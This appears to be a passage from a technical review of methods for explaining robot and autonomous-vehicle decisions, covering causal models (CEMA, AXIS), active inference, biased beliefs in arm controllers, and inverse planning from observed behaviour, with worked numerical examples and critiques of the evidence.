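Researchers simulated 20,000 attempts at a cube-stacking task. For each attempt, the simulator randomly chose the drop height, the sideways offsets from the lower cube, and the colours of both cubes. An algorithm then tested which variables were statistically independent of one another and found that height and offset affect whether the cube stays on top, but colour does not. Because the simulator set height and offset at random, no unobserved common cause could have produced their links to the outcome.

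To explain a failure, the robot divides each variable into intervals and starts from the attempt that failed. It checks every setup that differs by one step in one variable, then setups two steps away, and so on, until it finds one with a predicted chance of success above 80%. The explanation is the difference between that setup and the failed one, for example that the robot dropped the cube "too high and too far to the right of the lower cube".

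Marfil and colleagues class this method as reasoning about interventions, even though the result sounds like a counterfactual. The three-step calculation shows they are right, because Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's robot predicts only how often a different setup would succeed in general, such as the 0.9 success rate for clear corridors. It makes that prediction without inferring what was peculiar to the failed attempt, such as a slight twist of the gripper, and carrying it over to the new setup.

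The researchers tested the predictions on two real robots without retraining the model. Each robot made 180 attempts, five at each of 36 combinations of height and offset. The model's score, based on the gap between predicted and observed success rates, was 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. In a second task, a robot dropped a tennis ball into a plate, a bowl or a glass, and a model trained on 800,000 simulated drops scored 72%. The largest error was for the plate, which was much harder to hit in reality than in simulation, perhaps because the real one was not quite flat.

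Scores of around 70% leave a lot of room for wrong explanations. If the measure is one minus the average gap, predictions were off by about 30 percentage points on average, so a setup with a predicted success rate of 85% might succeed little more than half the time. The model was also too optimistic about high drops, so its explanations could treat a height as fine when the height was the problem. The experiments measured how well the model predicts success, but not how often the suggested change would have rescued a failed attempt, which is what a user would want to know.

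### Simulating alternatives without a fixed graph

Traffic is harder to capture in a causal graph than a pair of cubes is. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that it is difficult to list every causal factor and keep the model readable, that the graph can grow too large to use, and that it may need rebuilding whenever the situation changes. Their method, CEMA, needs only a simulator that can play a scene forward with some randomness.

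In one of their scenes, a self-driving car is heading straight through a junction. Another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA goes through three stages:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It plays the scene forward 100 times, with the other car choosing different destinations and routes.
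3. It compares the runs in which the self-driving car changed lanes with those in which it did not.

The comparison yields two kinds of reason. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA averages each outcome the car's planning takes into account, such as travel time, comfort and collisions, over each group of runs. Travel time differed most, so CEMA answers that changing lanes "will decrease the time to goal". To find what in the surroundings prompted the change, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from the other car's behaviour. In this model, the other car's lower speed was the most important factor during the manoeuvre.

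CEMA's reasons matched those of experts in all four scenes the researchers tried. They still matched when the researchers filled the lane-changing scene with 20 vehicles, which gave 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The ranking changed little with fewer runs or less accurate predictions of other drivers.

Correlation across simulated runs is weaker evidence than a causal test on each factor. A car that intends to turn right will both slow down and exit right, so these features are correlated, and the statistical model may attribute the effect of braking to the exit. An engineer could separate them by making the simulated car brake without turning. CEMA also redraws chance events after the rollback, so it describes how the car behaves in similar situations rather than exactly what would have happened on this occasion. One advantage is that the simulator is built on the car's own planner,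 so the explanation can reflect the expectations on which the car acted, even where the planner is wrong about other drivers.

In one study, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and human-written ones, which the researchers had selected for quality from an earlier group's answers. CEMA's explanations averaged 3.31 out of 5 and the human ones 3.15, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust in self-driving cars was slightly higher among people who had already read the explanations, but they had read both kinds, so the increase can't be attributed to CEMA's alone. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem. The comparison with experts is better evidence that the reasons are correct, though it covers only four scenes.

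### Letting a language model question the simulator

CEMA's researchers wrote each question in code by hand. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) replace both that step and CEMA's statistics with a language model. In their system, AXIS, the language model can use the simulator to add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently from a chosen moment, or look up what one was doing. After each simulation, the language model drafts an explanation and chooses what to try next, for up to ten rounds.

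In the lane-changing scene, one run might remove the car in front, and the self-driving car would stay in its lane. A second run could put that car back but force the self-driving car to stay in its lane, where it would slow down. Together, these runs would show that the car in front prompted the lane change and that changing lanes let the self-driving car avoid slowing down. This is closer to an engineer's experiment than CEMA's correlations are, because each run changes one chosen thing.

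The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenes with five language models released in 2024 and 2025. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 against one written by an expert, and used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. The table compares explanations that each model wrote from the scene description alone with those it wrote using AXIS.

| Language model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goal predicted, alone → AXIS | Action predicted, alone → AXIS |
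| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model with AXIS, but the comparison favours AXIS because the researchers reported the explanation from the round the judge had scored highest for each question, while a model working alone had one attempt. The prediction figures have standard errors of about ten percentage points, so most of the differences between them could be chance. The judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions with no explanation, and did no better with DeepSeek-R1's explanations, even when that model used AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues think the longer explanations from reasoning models confused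 the judge, and they call for a study with human participants.

The language models failed in three scenes where a vehicle hidden from view caused the car's behaviour. In one of them, the car sees another vehicle stop on a road where it has priority, infers that something must be coming from behind a building, and stops too. Although the prompt warned that hidden vehicles might be present, the models either missed the hidden cause or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. In two scenes with an irrational driver, they never tried making anyone drive irrationally, so the simulator could not reveal that this mattered. A simulator can only test the causes that a person or model proposes. Today's language models may well propose better ones, but these results don't show that.

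### When the model is wrong or incomplete

A causal graph can miss causes in a similar way. In the behaviour-tree method, the designer lists what each action can change. Suppose the delivery robot has a headlight whose glare sometimes makes the camera read "blocked", and the designer forgets to list the camera reading as something the headlight affects. The robot can still correctly explain the detour by the reading. But if the user asks why the camera read "blocked", the search will not include the headlight, and the answer won't show that a possible cause is missing.

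Love, Andriella and Alenyà analyse such omissions and accept that explanations are only as accurate and complete as the model. A designer who is unsure what an action affects can avoid omissions by connecting it to every state variable, but this makes the search much larger. In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's ball-dropping task, the algorithm found four links between properties of the containers but could not determine their directions, so the researchers set them using their own knowledge. Independence tests often leave this ambiguity because different graphs can imply the same independences.

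Unobserved common causes are harder to deal with, because they can make a wrong model fit the data well. Suppose a crowd fills the building for 20% of working hours, and a delivery by the detour takes six minutes then and two minutes otherwise. The robot cannot detect crowds, but staff can, and they order the detour only when there is a crowd. Every detour in the log therefore took six minutes. If the robot chose the detour regardless of crowds, it would average 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 minutes. A robot that learned from the log would avoid detours because its model would wrongly predict that they are slow, and it would give that as its explanation. Recording the crowds in the log would not correct the error, because the robot never took the detour in a quiet hour.

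Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro remove the problem inside a simulator by setting the causes at random, but differences between the simulator and the world remain. A robot that learns from its ordinary work often cannot set causes at random.

Cannizzaro's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2025), addresses this case by extending a planner for partially observed worlds to account for unobserved common causes. Planning requires the probability of an outcome when the robot sets its own action, which in the example is the difference between 2.8 and six minutes. Cannizzaro tests the planner in a small grid world with an unobserved common cause built in.

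The thesis also applies causal models to a robot arm that stacks blocks. The arm makes errors in both locating and placing blocks, so the model represents these errors as probabilities and uses a physics simulator to predict whether a tower will stand. The robot uses these predictions to choose its next placement from a grid of candidates. Cannizzaro evaluates the system in simulation and demonstrates it on a real robot.

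Cannizzaro explains an outcome afterwards with the full three-step calculation, modelling the actual world and an altered one side by side with the same hidden variables. For a fallen tower, that would mean keeping the placement error inferred from this attempt and changing only where the robot aimed. This supplies the step that Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method leaves out. Cannizzaro's method still needs correct equations, as the two cameras showed, and testing its explanations with human participants is left to future work.

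### Choosing among equally good answers

Even a correct model can find more than one explanation for the same failure. In one of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's examples, a robot dropped a cube from about five centimetres, roughly one centimetre off centre, and it fell. Either dropping it from one interval lower or centring it would have prevented the failure. Both explanations are one step away in the search, so the robot gives whichever it reaches first, which depends on the order of the variables in the program.

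The researchers defend the nearest success as the simplest explanation. But "near" means few steps between intervals, and whoever prepares the data chooses how wide those intervals are. A step in height and a step sideways may not be equally easy for the robot or equally interesting to the user. Someone who wants to repair the arm may care more about the sideways error, since a robot can easily lower its hand but may not be able to detect that its aim is off.

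Love, Andriella and Alenyà return every minimal explanation, which avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves the user with a list. They suggest filtering it, for instance by keeping only variables for which any change would have altered the decision, or by preferring likely changes, but they have not yet built these filters. Cannizzaro compares three ways of assigning credit: the single change most likely to alter the outcome, the most effective combination of changes, and a measure of responsibility. In the usual definition of responsibility, a cause that is decisive on its own scores 1, and one that becomes decisive only after one other change scores 1/2. At half past twelve, the camera reading and the lunchtime rule would each score 1/2.

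CEMA and AXIS draw instead on a psychological theory of how people choose among causes. When a drunk driver hits a tree, the crash would not have happened without the drink, and perhaps not without that tree. People tend to blame the drink. According to the theory, this is because they imagine similar situations, in which crashes are linked more reliably to drunk drivers than to any particular tree. Ranking causes this way gives the user one answer instead of 38. But the ranking depends on which situations the simulator treats as similar, so a rare cause can rank low even when it was decisive in the actual case.

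## Active inference: decisions from explicit beliefs

Most of the causal models above explain decisions that the robot makes by other means. An active inference robot uses a probability model of its world to make decisions, so the same model can help explain them. The framework comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston proposed that the brain predicts its sensory input and works to keep its prediction errors small. The brain can reduce these errors by changing its beliefs (perception) or by changing the world (action).

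### The generative model

A generative model describes how hidden causes produce observations. Pezzato, Hernández Corbato and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution*, set out the version that robots use to choose between separate actions. For the delivery robot it would contain:

- A prior, the probability of each state before any reading. The corridor is blocked with probability 0.2.
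- A likelihood, the probability of each observation in each state. The camera is right 90% of the time.
- Transitions, the effects of each action. If the robot goes straight on, it arrives on time when the corridor is clear and late when it is blocked. If it takes the detour, it arrives on time with probability 0.6 either way.
- Preferences over outcomes. On time has 0.9 and late has 0.1.

The 0.9 is a preference, not a forecast. The designer writes it as a probability so that the robot can compare it with its own predictions.

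*Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo et al., 2021) distinguishes the generative model from the generative process, the real system that produces the data. The robot's behaviour follows from the model, so an explanation drawn from it describes the corridor as modelled, which may differ from the actual corridor.

### Variational free energy and the belief

When a reading o arrives, the robot looks for the belief q(s) about the state s that minimises the variational free energy:

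F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Here it measures how far the belief is from the prior, which is called the belief's complexity. The term after the minus sign is accuracy, the average log probability of the actual reading under the belief. A belief with low free energy explains the reading without moving further from the prior than necessary.

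For a "blocked" reading, three candidate beliefs in a blockage compare as follows:

| Belief | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 | −1.863 | 1.863 |
| 0.69 | 0.566 | −0.781 | 1.347 |
| 0.9 | 1.146 | −0.325 | 1.471 |

A robot would ignore its camera if it stayed at 0.2 and ignore how rare blockages are if it jumped to 0.9. Free energy is lowest at 0.69, the answer Bayes' rule gave. Its value there is 1.347, or −ln 0.26, where 0.26 is the overall probability of a "blocked" reading. This value is the surprise of the reading, and Lanillos and colleagues show that free energy can never fall below it.

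With two states, this is a roundabout way to apply Bayes' rule. It becomes useful when the robot has too many possible states to sum over, as with a seven-joint arm. The robot can then improve its belief in small steps, each of which lowers the free energy.

### Expected free energy and the choice

The robot scores each plan π by its expected free energy. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) describes it as the sum of risk and ambiguity:

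G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E_Q(s | π)[H[P(o | s)]]

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the robot predicts under the plan, Q(o | π), and the outcomes it prefers, P(o). Ambiguity is the average entropy H of the observations, meaning how unpredictable they would be even if the robot knew the true state.

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) measures risk over states instead of observations. For the parcel, the two measures are equal and ambiguity is zero, because being on time or late is part of the state and the robot observes it directly. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) adds the ambiguity term only when the robot observes the state imperfectly.

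At a belief of 0.69 in a blockage, going straight on gives a 0.31 chance of being on time:

Straight on: 0.31 × ln(0.31 / 0.9) + 0.69 × ln(0.69 / 0.1) ≈ 1.00

Detour: 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31

To turn scores into probabilities, the robot computes e^(−G) for each plan and divides each result by the total. The detour gets 0.67 and going straight on gets 0.33. The full formula also subtracts each plan's variational free energy, but both plans share the same past, so it cancels. If the camera had read "clear", the belief would be 0.03 and going straight on would score 0.04, lower and therefore better than the detour's 0.31.

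The better score determines the robot's choice only if the robot always takes the most probable plan, as Pezzato and colleagues' robots do. A robot that draws a plan at random from these probabilities would go straight on after a third of "blocked" readings and take the detour after 43% of "clear" ones. A full explanation of those deliveries would have to include the random draw.

The risk term can also lead the robot to reject a plan for being too reliable, and a truthful explanation would have to give that as the reason. A plan that was certain to arrive on time would score ln(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.11, which is worse than the 0.04 for a plan that is late 3% of the time. This happens because the robot is trying to match the preferred distribution, including its 10% of late arrivals. A designer who wants the parcel on time every time has to set the preference closer to 1.

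Expected free energy can also make a robot look before it acts. *A Concise Mathematical Description* gives an equivalent formula in which a good plan has high utility, meaning it leads to preferred outcomes, and high information gain, the average amount by which the robot's belief will change. Suppose the delivery robot could take a second camera reading. The expected information gain is 0.32 at a belief of 0.69 but only 0.05 at a belief of 0.03, so the robot has much more reason to look again when it is unsure. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* states that only information gain remains when the preferences are removed.

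*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) points out that variational free energy is a bound on surprise, while expected free energy is not a bound. This difference matters little for explaining a robot's decisions, as long as the robot actually computes expected free energy and acts on it.

### From scores to reasons

The robot can now answer the question "Why didn't you go straight on?" It could reply that it thought the corridor was probably blocked, and that it estimated a 31% chance of arriving on time by going straight and a 60% chance by taking the detour. This answer is faithful because the robot used these numbers to choose its route. The robot also keeps the 0.31 probability that the corridor was clear and can mention it, whereas the Baxter's logic program stored a confident observation as certain.

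The robot can find what would have changed its decision by altering one number and scoring the plans again. It would go straight on if its belief in a blockage were below 0.4, because it would then be more likely to be on time that way than by the detour. In the behaviour tree for the same corridor, the designer set the threshold at 0.5, whereas here it follows from how often the detour is late.

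The robot's strong preference for being on time is also part of the reason for the detour. If it had no preference between arriving on time and arriving late (0.5 each), the detour would score 0.02 and going straight on 0.07, and it would choose the detour with a probability of only 0.51.

Like the rule-based robots, the robot cannot name a cause that its model leaves out, such as a smear on the lens. It can report a 10% error rate, because the designer put that rate in the model, but not what caused a particular error.

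### The claim that such robots are explainable by construction

Several researchers argue that active inference makes robots explainable without an additional mechanism. Da Costa, Lanillos and colleagues (2022), in *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics*, base this argument on features of the generative model. A user can set the priors, including the preferences, and so knows what the robot is trying to achieve. The robot plans by imagining actions and assessing their consequences, and a person could monitor this process as it happens. If the plan looks wrong, the robot can hand control back. Designers can also draw the model as a graph of causes to see how one belief leads to another.

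The article is a perspective without experiments, and these claims are about what the mathematics permits. The graph shows causal relations between the robot's own representations, and it would be just as clear if those representations were wrong about the world.

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) go further in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*. They write that, at one level, committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because a user or stakeholder who is fluent in such models can inspect the agent's beliefs directly. The parts of the model are labelled, so an auditor can see what each contributed. Few owners of a household robot, however, will be fluent in these models.

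For everyone else, they propose an architecture with three levels. The lowest level chooses actions. The middle level takes the lowest level's beliefs as data and draws inferences about them, much as attention does in people. The highest level tracks where that attention is directed. A language model then puts the result into words.

Parr and Pezzulo have simulated an agent that explains its own choices, but Albarracin and colleagues have only proposed their system. Several of them work at VERSES, a company whose research builds on active inference. The language model also brings back the risk of confabulation that the labelled model was supposed to remove.

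Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) give the most recent version of the argument in *Active Inference*. They make explainability one of three criteria for agency and describe a chain that runs from beliefs, through preferences and the scoring of plans, to an action. An observer can retrieve each step. They add that when such an agent does something unexpected, the fault must lie in its beliefs, its preferences or its model, because the decision rule never changes. That would help an engineer find a bug.

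Wilson and colleagues simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. A cue showed which arm held the cheese, and the agent could not leave either arm after entering it. They computed the agent's empowerment, the amount of control its actions give it over what it observes next. This was 1 bit at the start, 0 in either arm and 1.585 after the cue, when the agent could tell all three of its actions apart. The cue is worth visiting for its own sake because it supplies one bit of information.

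These results show that gathering information can increase control. They are not evidence about whether an observer could understand the agent, because no observers took part and the researchers had set its beliefs by hand. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that people will have to govern highly capable agents by shaping their preferences instead of constraining them from outside, but one small maze is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

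### Reaching with an arm

Active inference works on real robots. *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots* (Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng, 2019) uses it to make an iCub, a child-sized humanoid, reach for objects. The hidden state is the angles of four joints, which the robot infers from joint sensors and from where its cameras see its hand. Its model predicts that the hand will move to the target, and the robot moves its arm to make the prediction come true.

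With active inference, the iCub's hand missed the eight corners of an imaginary box by 0.67 cm on average, compared with 1.69 cm with inverse kinematics, the robot's standard method. Much of the improvement may come from visual feedback, because active inference kept correcting the movement using camera images, while inverse kinematics calculated the joint angles in advance. Adding random errors of around 10 degrees to the joint sensors made little difference to reaching, but at 40 degrees the arm oscillated and took much longer.

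One test shows how a belief can explain a puzzling movement. The robot recognised its hand by a coloured marker. An experimenter took the marker off, put a similar one on a tool and moved the tool sideways. The arm moved the opposite way because the robot had inferred that its hand was drifting off target and was correcting for it. Oliver and colleagues compare this to the rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own.

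Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato (2019), in *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference*, applied the same idea to an industrial arm with seven joints. Their controller was fast enough to control the arm as it moved, whereas an earlier program had needed about a second for each step. It also adapted better than an established adaptive controller when the arm's dynamics changed. Meo, Franzese and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation through prediction*, added camera images and found that the arm needed no retuning to cope with people disturbing it.

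Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) showed in *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* that these controllers are closely related to PID control, a standard engineering method that corrects an error according to its size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. This helps explain why the controllers perform well, but their performance is not evidence about how well they can explain a robot's decisions. Their beliefs are about joint angles and speeds, which would help a technician but not a user who wants to know why the robot is reaching for the cup.

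### Choosing actions inside a behaviour tree

In work by Pezzato, Hernández Corbato and colleagues, robots hold beliefs that a user could understand, such as whether an object is within reach or a shelf is free. A behaviour tree outlines the task, but some of its nodes specify a desired state instead of an action. For those nodes, the robot uses active inference to choose the action.

In one of their simulations, a robot has to put an object on a table and finds a box in the way. It proceeds as follows:

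1. Placing the object would satisfy the tree, but this requires a free spot. The robot adds a free spot to its preferences, with a strength of 2 where the tree's own preferences have 1.
2. Pushing the box would free the spot, but this requires an empty gripper. The robot adds an empty gripper, also at 2, which outweighs the tree's preference for holding the object.
3. It sets the object down on a plate that it carries, and pushes the box away.
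4. The added preferences lapse. It picks the object up again and puts it on the table.

A bystander could see from the robot's list of preferences why it put down the object it was supposed to deliver. The list shows that the robot briefly gave an empty gripper higher priority, and why. Pezzato and colleagues were studying adaptation, so they did not have the robot give such explanations. Their behaviour tree needed 6 nodes, 78% fewer than the 27 in an ordinary tree that covers every mishap, although they report the reduction as 88%. They used the same tree on a real robot, a TIAGo, to stock a shelf in a mock shop.

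This is also the best support for the claim about handing back control. A designer can put a safety condition at the left of the tree, for example that the battery is above a critical level. The robot checks this first, and if the condition isn't met, a fixed routine overrides whatever active inference would have chosen. Control passes to a routine rather than a person, but something outside the inference can still interrupt it.

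The beliefs are less informative than those in the corridor example. The likelihood matches each observation to one state, with no error rate like the camera's 10%. Before checking whether an action is possible, the robot replaces its belief with the most probable state, so it treats a state with a probability of 0.92 as certain. If two actions have the same effect, the robot tries them in the order the designer listed them, and that order is the only accurate explanation it can give a user for choosing one over the other.

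### A pedestrian who may not be there

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) simulates a car approaching an obstacle, such as a bus, with a pedestrian hidden behind it. The car represents its belief as 100 weighted guesses, each specifying whether there is a pedestrian and, if so, where they are and how fast they are moving. It samples 100 possible plans and scores them on expected free energy, which rewards safe and efficient driving as well as a better view behind the obstacle.

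In an ordinary update, the car's belief that a pedestrian is present fades while nobody is visible. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a rule that resets the belief to its starting value for as long as the car cannot see the spot in question. In one run without the rule, the belief fell to zero, and the car sped up and hit a pedestrian who stepped out. With the rule, the belief persisted, and the car slowed down and got past safely. The curves of belief and speed show why the cars behaved differently.

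Each method drove 600 runs, spread over five kinds of awkward pedestrian:

| Method | Collisions | Average time for a safe pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacts only to what it sees | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Slows to a fixed speed near obstacles | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Learned by trial and error | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Active inference | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The active inference car began each run with a belief of 0.8 that a pedestrian was present. All five test scenarios contain a pedestrian, so a car with this starting belief was bound to do well, and the tests do not show how much time it would waste on empty roads.

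When the researchers changed only the starting belief, collisions fell from 75% at a belief of 0 to 29.3% at 0.2, 12% at 0.4 and 5.3% at 0.8. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it shows that the belief causes the caution. It is the clearest evidence in the active inference work discussed here that a robot explaining its caution by citing its belief would be citing a real cause.

The car's decisions also depend on possibilities that its recorded belief leaves out. While planning, the car adds to some of its guesses an imagined pedestrian who suddenly surges forward, turns back or freezes. It then discards these additions, so they never appear in the recorded belief. In the main experiment, they affected 30% of the guesses. Without them, collisions rose from 5.3% to 9.5%. If the car braked because of an imagined surge, an explanation based only on the recorded belief would omit part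 of the reason.

Chen and colleagues call the car's behaviour explainable because its speed reflects its belief. They have not asked people whether the behaviour makes sense to them, and their planned user studies are about comfort and social acceptability.

### A belief that leans towards the goal

The argument for explainability assumes that a robot's belief is its best estimate of the facts. In the standard controller for arms, it is not. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, trace the problem to the way the controller represents its goal. It has no separate place for preferences, so the designer writes the goal into the prior, as a prediction that the arm will move there. The belief μ about a joint's angle then settles at:

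μ = (σ_μ y + σ_y μ_g − σ_y μ′) / (σ_μ + σ_y)

Here y is the sensor reading, μ_g the goal and μ′ the believed speed. The variances σ_y and σ_μ are the uncertainty the controller assigns to its sensor and its prediction. The belief is a compromise between the measured joint position and the goal position.

In one simulation, an obstacle held a joint at −0.355 radians, short of its goal of −0.2. With both variances at 1 and a believed speed of 0.053, the belief was (−0.355 − 0.2 − 0.053) / 2 = −0.304, about a third of the way from the joint's actual position to the goal. Over 100 simulated reaches with collisions, the typical error in the belief was 0.17 radians, or almost 10 degrees. Oliver and colleagues recorded the same effect on the iCub, whose believed joint angles jumped towards each new target and away from the sensor values.

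If such a robot explained itself by reporting its belief, it would say it was nearly at its goal while jammed against an obstacle. The report would be false, even though it would faithfully describe the belief that drives the arm. The error is largest when the arm cannot reach its goal, which is when somebody is most likely to ask for an explanation.

The bias also affects other quantities that the robot's explanations might use. If the robot learns how noisy its sensor is, it does so from the gap between the readings and its belief. It can therefore count bias in the belief as sensor noise, and wrongly attribute a decision to a sensor that works well. The same gap can trigger false alarms in fault-detection systems.

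Baioumy and colleagues fix this by treating the motor command as a separate variable and putting the goal into the probability of a command given the state, p(u | x). The goal then has no effect on the belief about the joint, which is a weighted average of the sensor reading and a prediction from the joint's previous position and speed. In the same collision test, the error in the belief fell to 0.0005 radians. They first developed this controller for arms with faulty sensors, in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021).

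The new, unbiased controller also overshot less once the obstacle was gone, by 12% on average compared with 44% for the standard controller, which pushes harder the longer something blocks it. When people pushed and held a real Panda arm, only the standard controller overshot. But in simulated reaches without a collision, the unbiased controller overshot more, took longer to settle and ended slightly further from the target, so an engineer who cares only about accuracy in an empty workspace might prefer the standard one.

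According to Lanillos and colleagues, a robot's preferences drive both its estimates and its actions as a consequence of active inference. Baioumy and colleagues regard the bias as a choice made in one design, and their working alternative strongly supports this view. The corridor robot also avoids the problem, because it uses its preference for being on time only to score its plans. Its belief in a blockage stays at 0.69 however strong that preference is.

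### Too many plans and too few labels

The corridor example has only two plans. A robot with five actions that looks ten steps ahead has nearly ten million, and Pezzato, Hernández Corbato and colleagues consider scoring them all to take too much computation. Their behaviour tree avoids this search by setting subgoals that normally take one action each. Chen and colleagues' car scores a sample of 100 plans, which takes about 18 milliseconds on a graphics card.

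These shortcuts affect what the robot can explain. With the tree, the designer chose each subgoal, so the robot has no score to explain it. With sampling, a passenger may ask about a manoeuvre that was not among the 100. The car could score it afterwards, but its answer would describe a comparison it did not make when deciding.

Designers can write the model by hand when the states are few and obvious, such as "blocked" and "clear". For camera images and cluttered rooms, they usually use neural networks, which Lanillos and colleagues accept as another way of representing the same functions. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025), for example, the robot uses recordings of people operating it to learn the hidden states and how they change. To reduce the computation needed for planning, it also learns a compact set of abstract actions and a simpler world model that predicts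 what each action leads to.

That makes the approach more practical but doesn't make the robot's decisions easier to explain. A robot with a learned model still has a belief and scores its plans, but its belief is about a state made of unlabelled numbers, so Albarracin and colleagues' auditor could not read an explanation from it. Wilson and colleagues suggest training models in which each variable stands for one meaningful feature of the environment, but they have not built one for a robot.

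Da Costa and colleagues concede that nobody has yet scaled active inference as far as deep reinforcement learning, and they list learning the model from data as an open problem. Solving it may well weaken their case for explainability, because that case rests on models that people have specified and labelled.

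## Inferring the reasons for an action from behaviour

Active inference robots can report beliefs that their designers have labelled. Someone who cannot inspect a robot's internal states, or who finds only unlabelled numbers there, can still use several methods to infer its goal from its actions, much as the delivery robot infers the state of a corridor from a camera reading. A robot can also apply these methods to its own past actions, but it can get its own reasons wrong.

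### Inverse planning

Planning runs from a goal to actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, run it backwards. They assume that agents tend to choose actions that achieve their goals efficiently, given what they believe. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), can favour some goals from the start. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, gives nearby goals a higher one. The other term requires a model of how the agent chooses. Since no agent chooses perfectly, the usual model turns the costs of actions into probabilities, much as active inference does with the scores of plans:

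P(a | g) = e^(−β C_g(a)) / Σ e^(−β C_g(a′))

Here C_g(a) is the cost of reaching goal g by starting with action a, and the sum covers every available action a′. β sets how reliably the agent picks the lowest-cost action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is high, it almost always picks that action.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the junction where it can go straight or take the detour. An observer knows the robot is heading for either the mailroom or its charger, and sets β to 1.

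| Goal | Minutes if straight on | Minutes by the detour | Probability of taking the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mailroom | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Charger | 7 | 5 | 0.88 |

After the robot takes the detour, the probability that it is going to charge is 0.88 if both goals were equally likely beforehand. If it charges on only one trip in ten, the probability is 0.45, so the mailroom is still slightly more likely. The result also depends on the assumed reliability. With equal priors and β at 0.25, the probability of the charger is only 0.62, because a careless robot's route is weaker evidence of where it is going.

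Baker and colleagues found that models of this kind were good at predicting the judgments of people who watched figures move through simple mazes. This suggests that bystanders will interpret a robot's movement in a similar way, but it does not show that their interpretations will be correct.

### Two reasons for one action

Until the robot reaches the junction, driving forward is the best way to either destination, so each step forward is equally probable under both goals and the observer learns nothing from it about which goal the robot has. Baker and colleagues give the example of a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which helps with both a frittata and a soufflé.

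Beliefs create a harder ambiguity. Suppose the robot is going to the mailroom but believes that the corridor is blocked. It expects that going straight on would take eight minutes, including the time to turn back, so it takes the detour with probability 0.88. A robot that wants to charge and believes the corridor is clear takes the detour with the same probability. Seeing the detour therefore doesn't change the relative probability of the two explanations, which depends only on the observer's priors. If the robot charges on a tenth of its trips and independently believes the corridor is blocked on a fifth of all trips, the mailroom explanation is more than twice as likely (0.9 × 0.2 against 0.1 × 0.8).

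*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together from a sequence of actions. Baker and colleagues' maze models instead assume that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs are always true. An observer who assumes this about a robot, and can see that the corridor is clear, will wrongly favour the charger as the explanation. The robot's later movements or its battery level may show which explanation is right.

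The assumption of near-rational choice can also fail. The formula treats mistakes as random slips, but a robot with a limited planner makes systematic ones, such as following a half-finished plan into a dead end and backing out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts and plans again. The paper's program inferred goals accurately even from attempts that failed or doubled back, and did better than earlier methods based on inferring rewards.

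Like the simulators that test causes of a car's behaviour, inverse planning can only evaluate reasons that somebody has proposed. If the robot took its detour because of the lunchtime rule, an observer who considers only a blocked corridor and the goal of charging will still divide all the probability between those two reasons, even though neither is correct.

### Attributing intentions to automated vehicles

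In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of rational choice. They record what an agent does and count how often it takes each action in each kind of situation. From these records they build a policy graph. Its nodes are situations described in words, such as "moving slowly, pedestrian ahead", and each link gives the probability that the agent takes a particular action and ends up in a particular next situation. They can build the graph without access to the agent's program or reward function.

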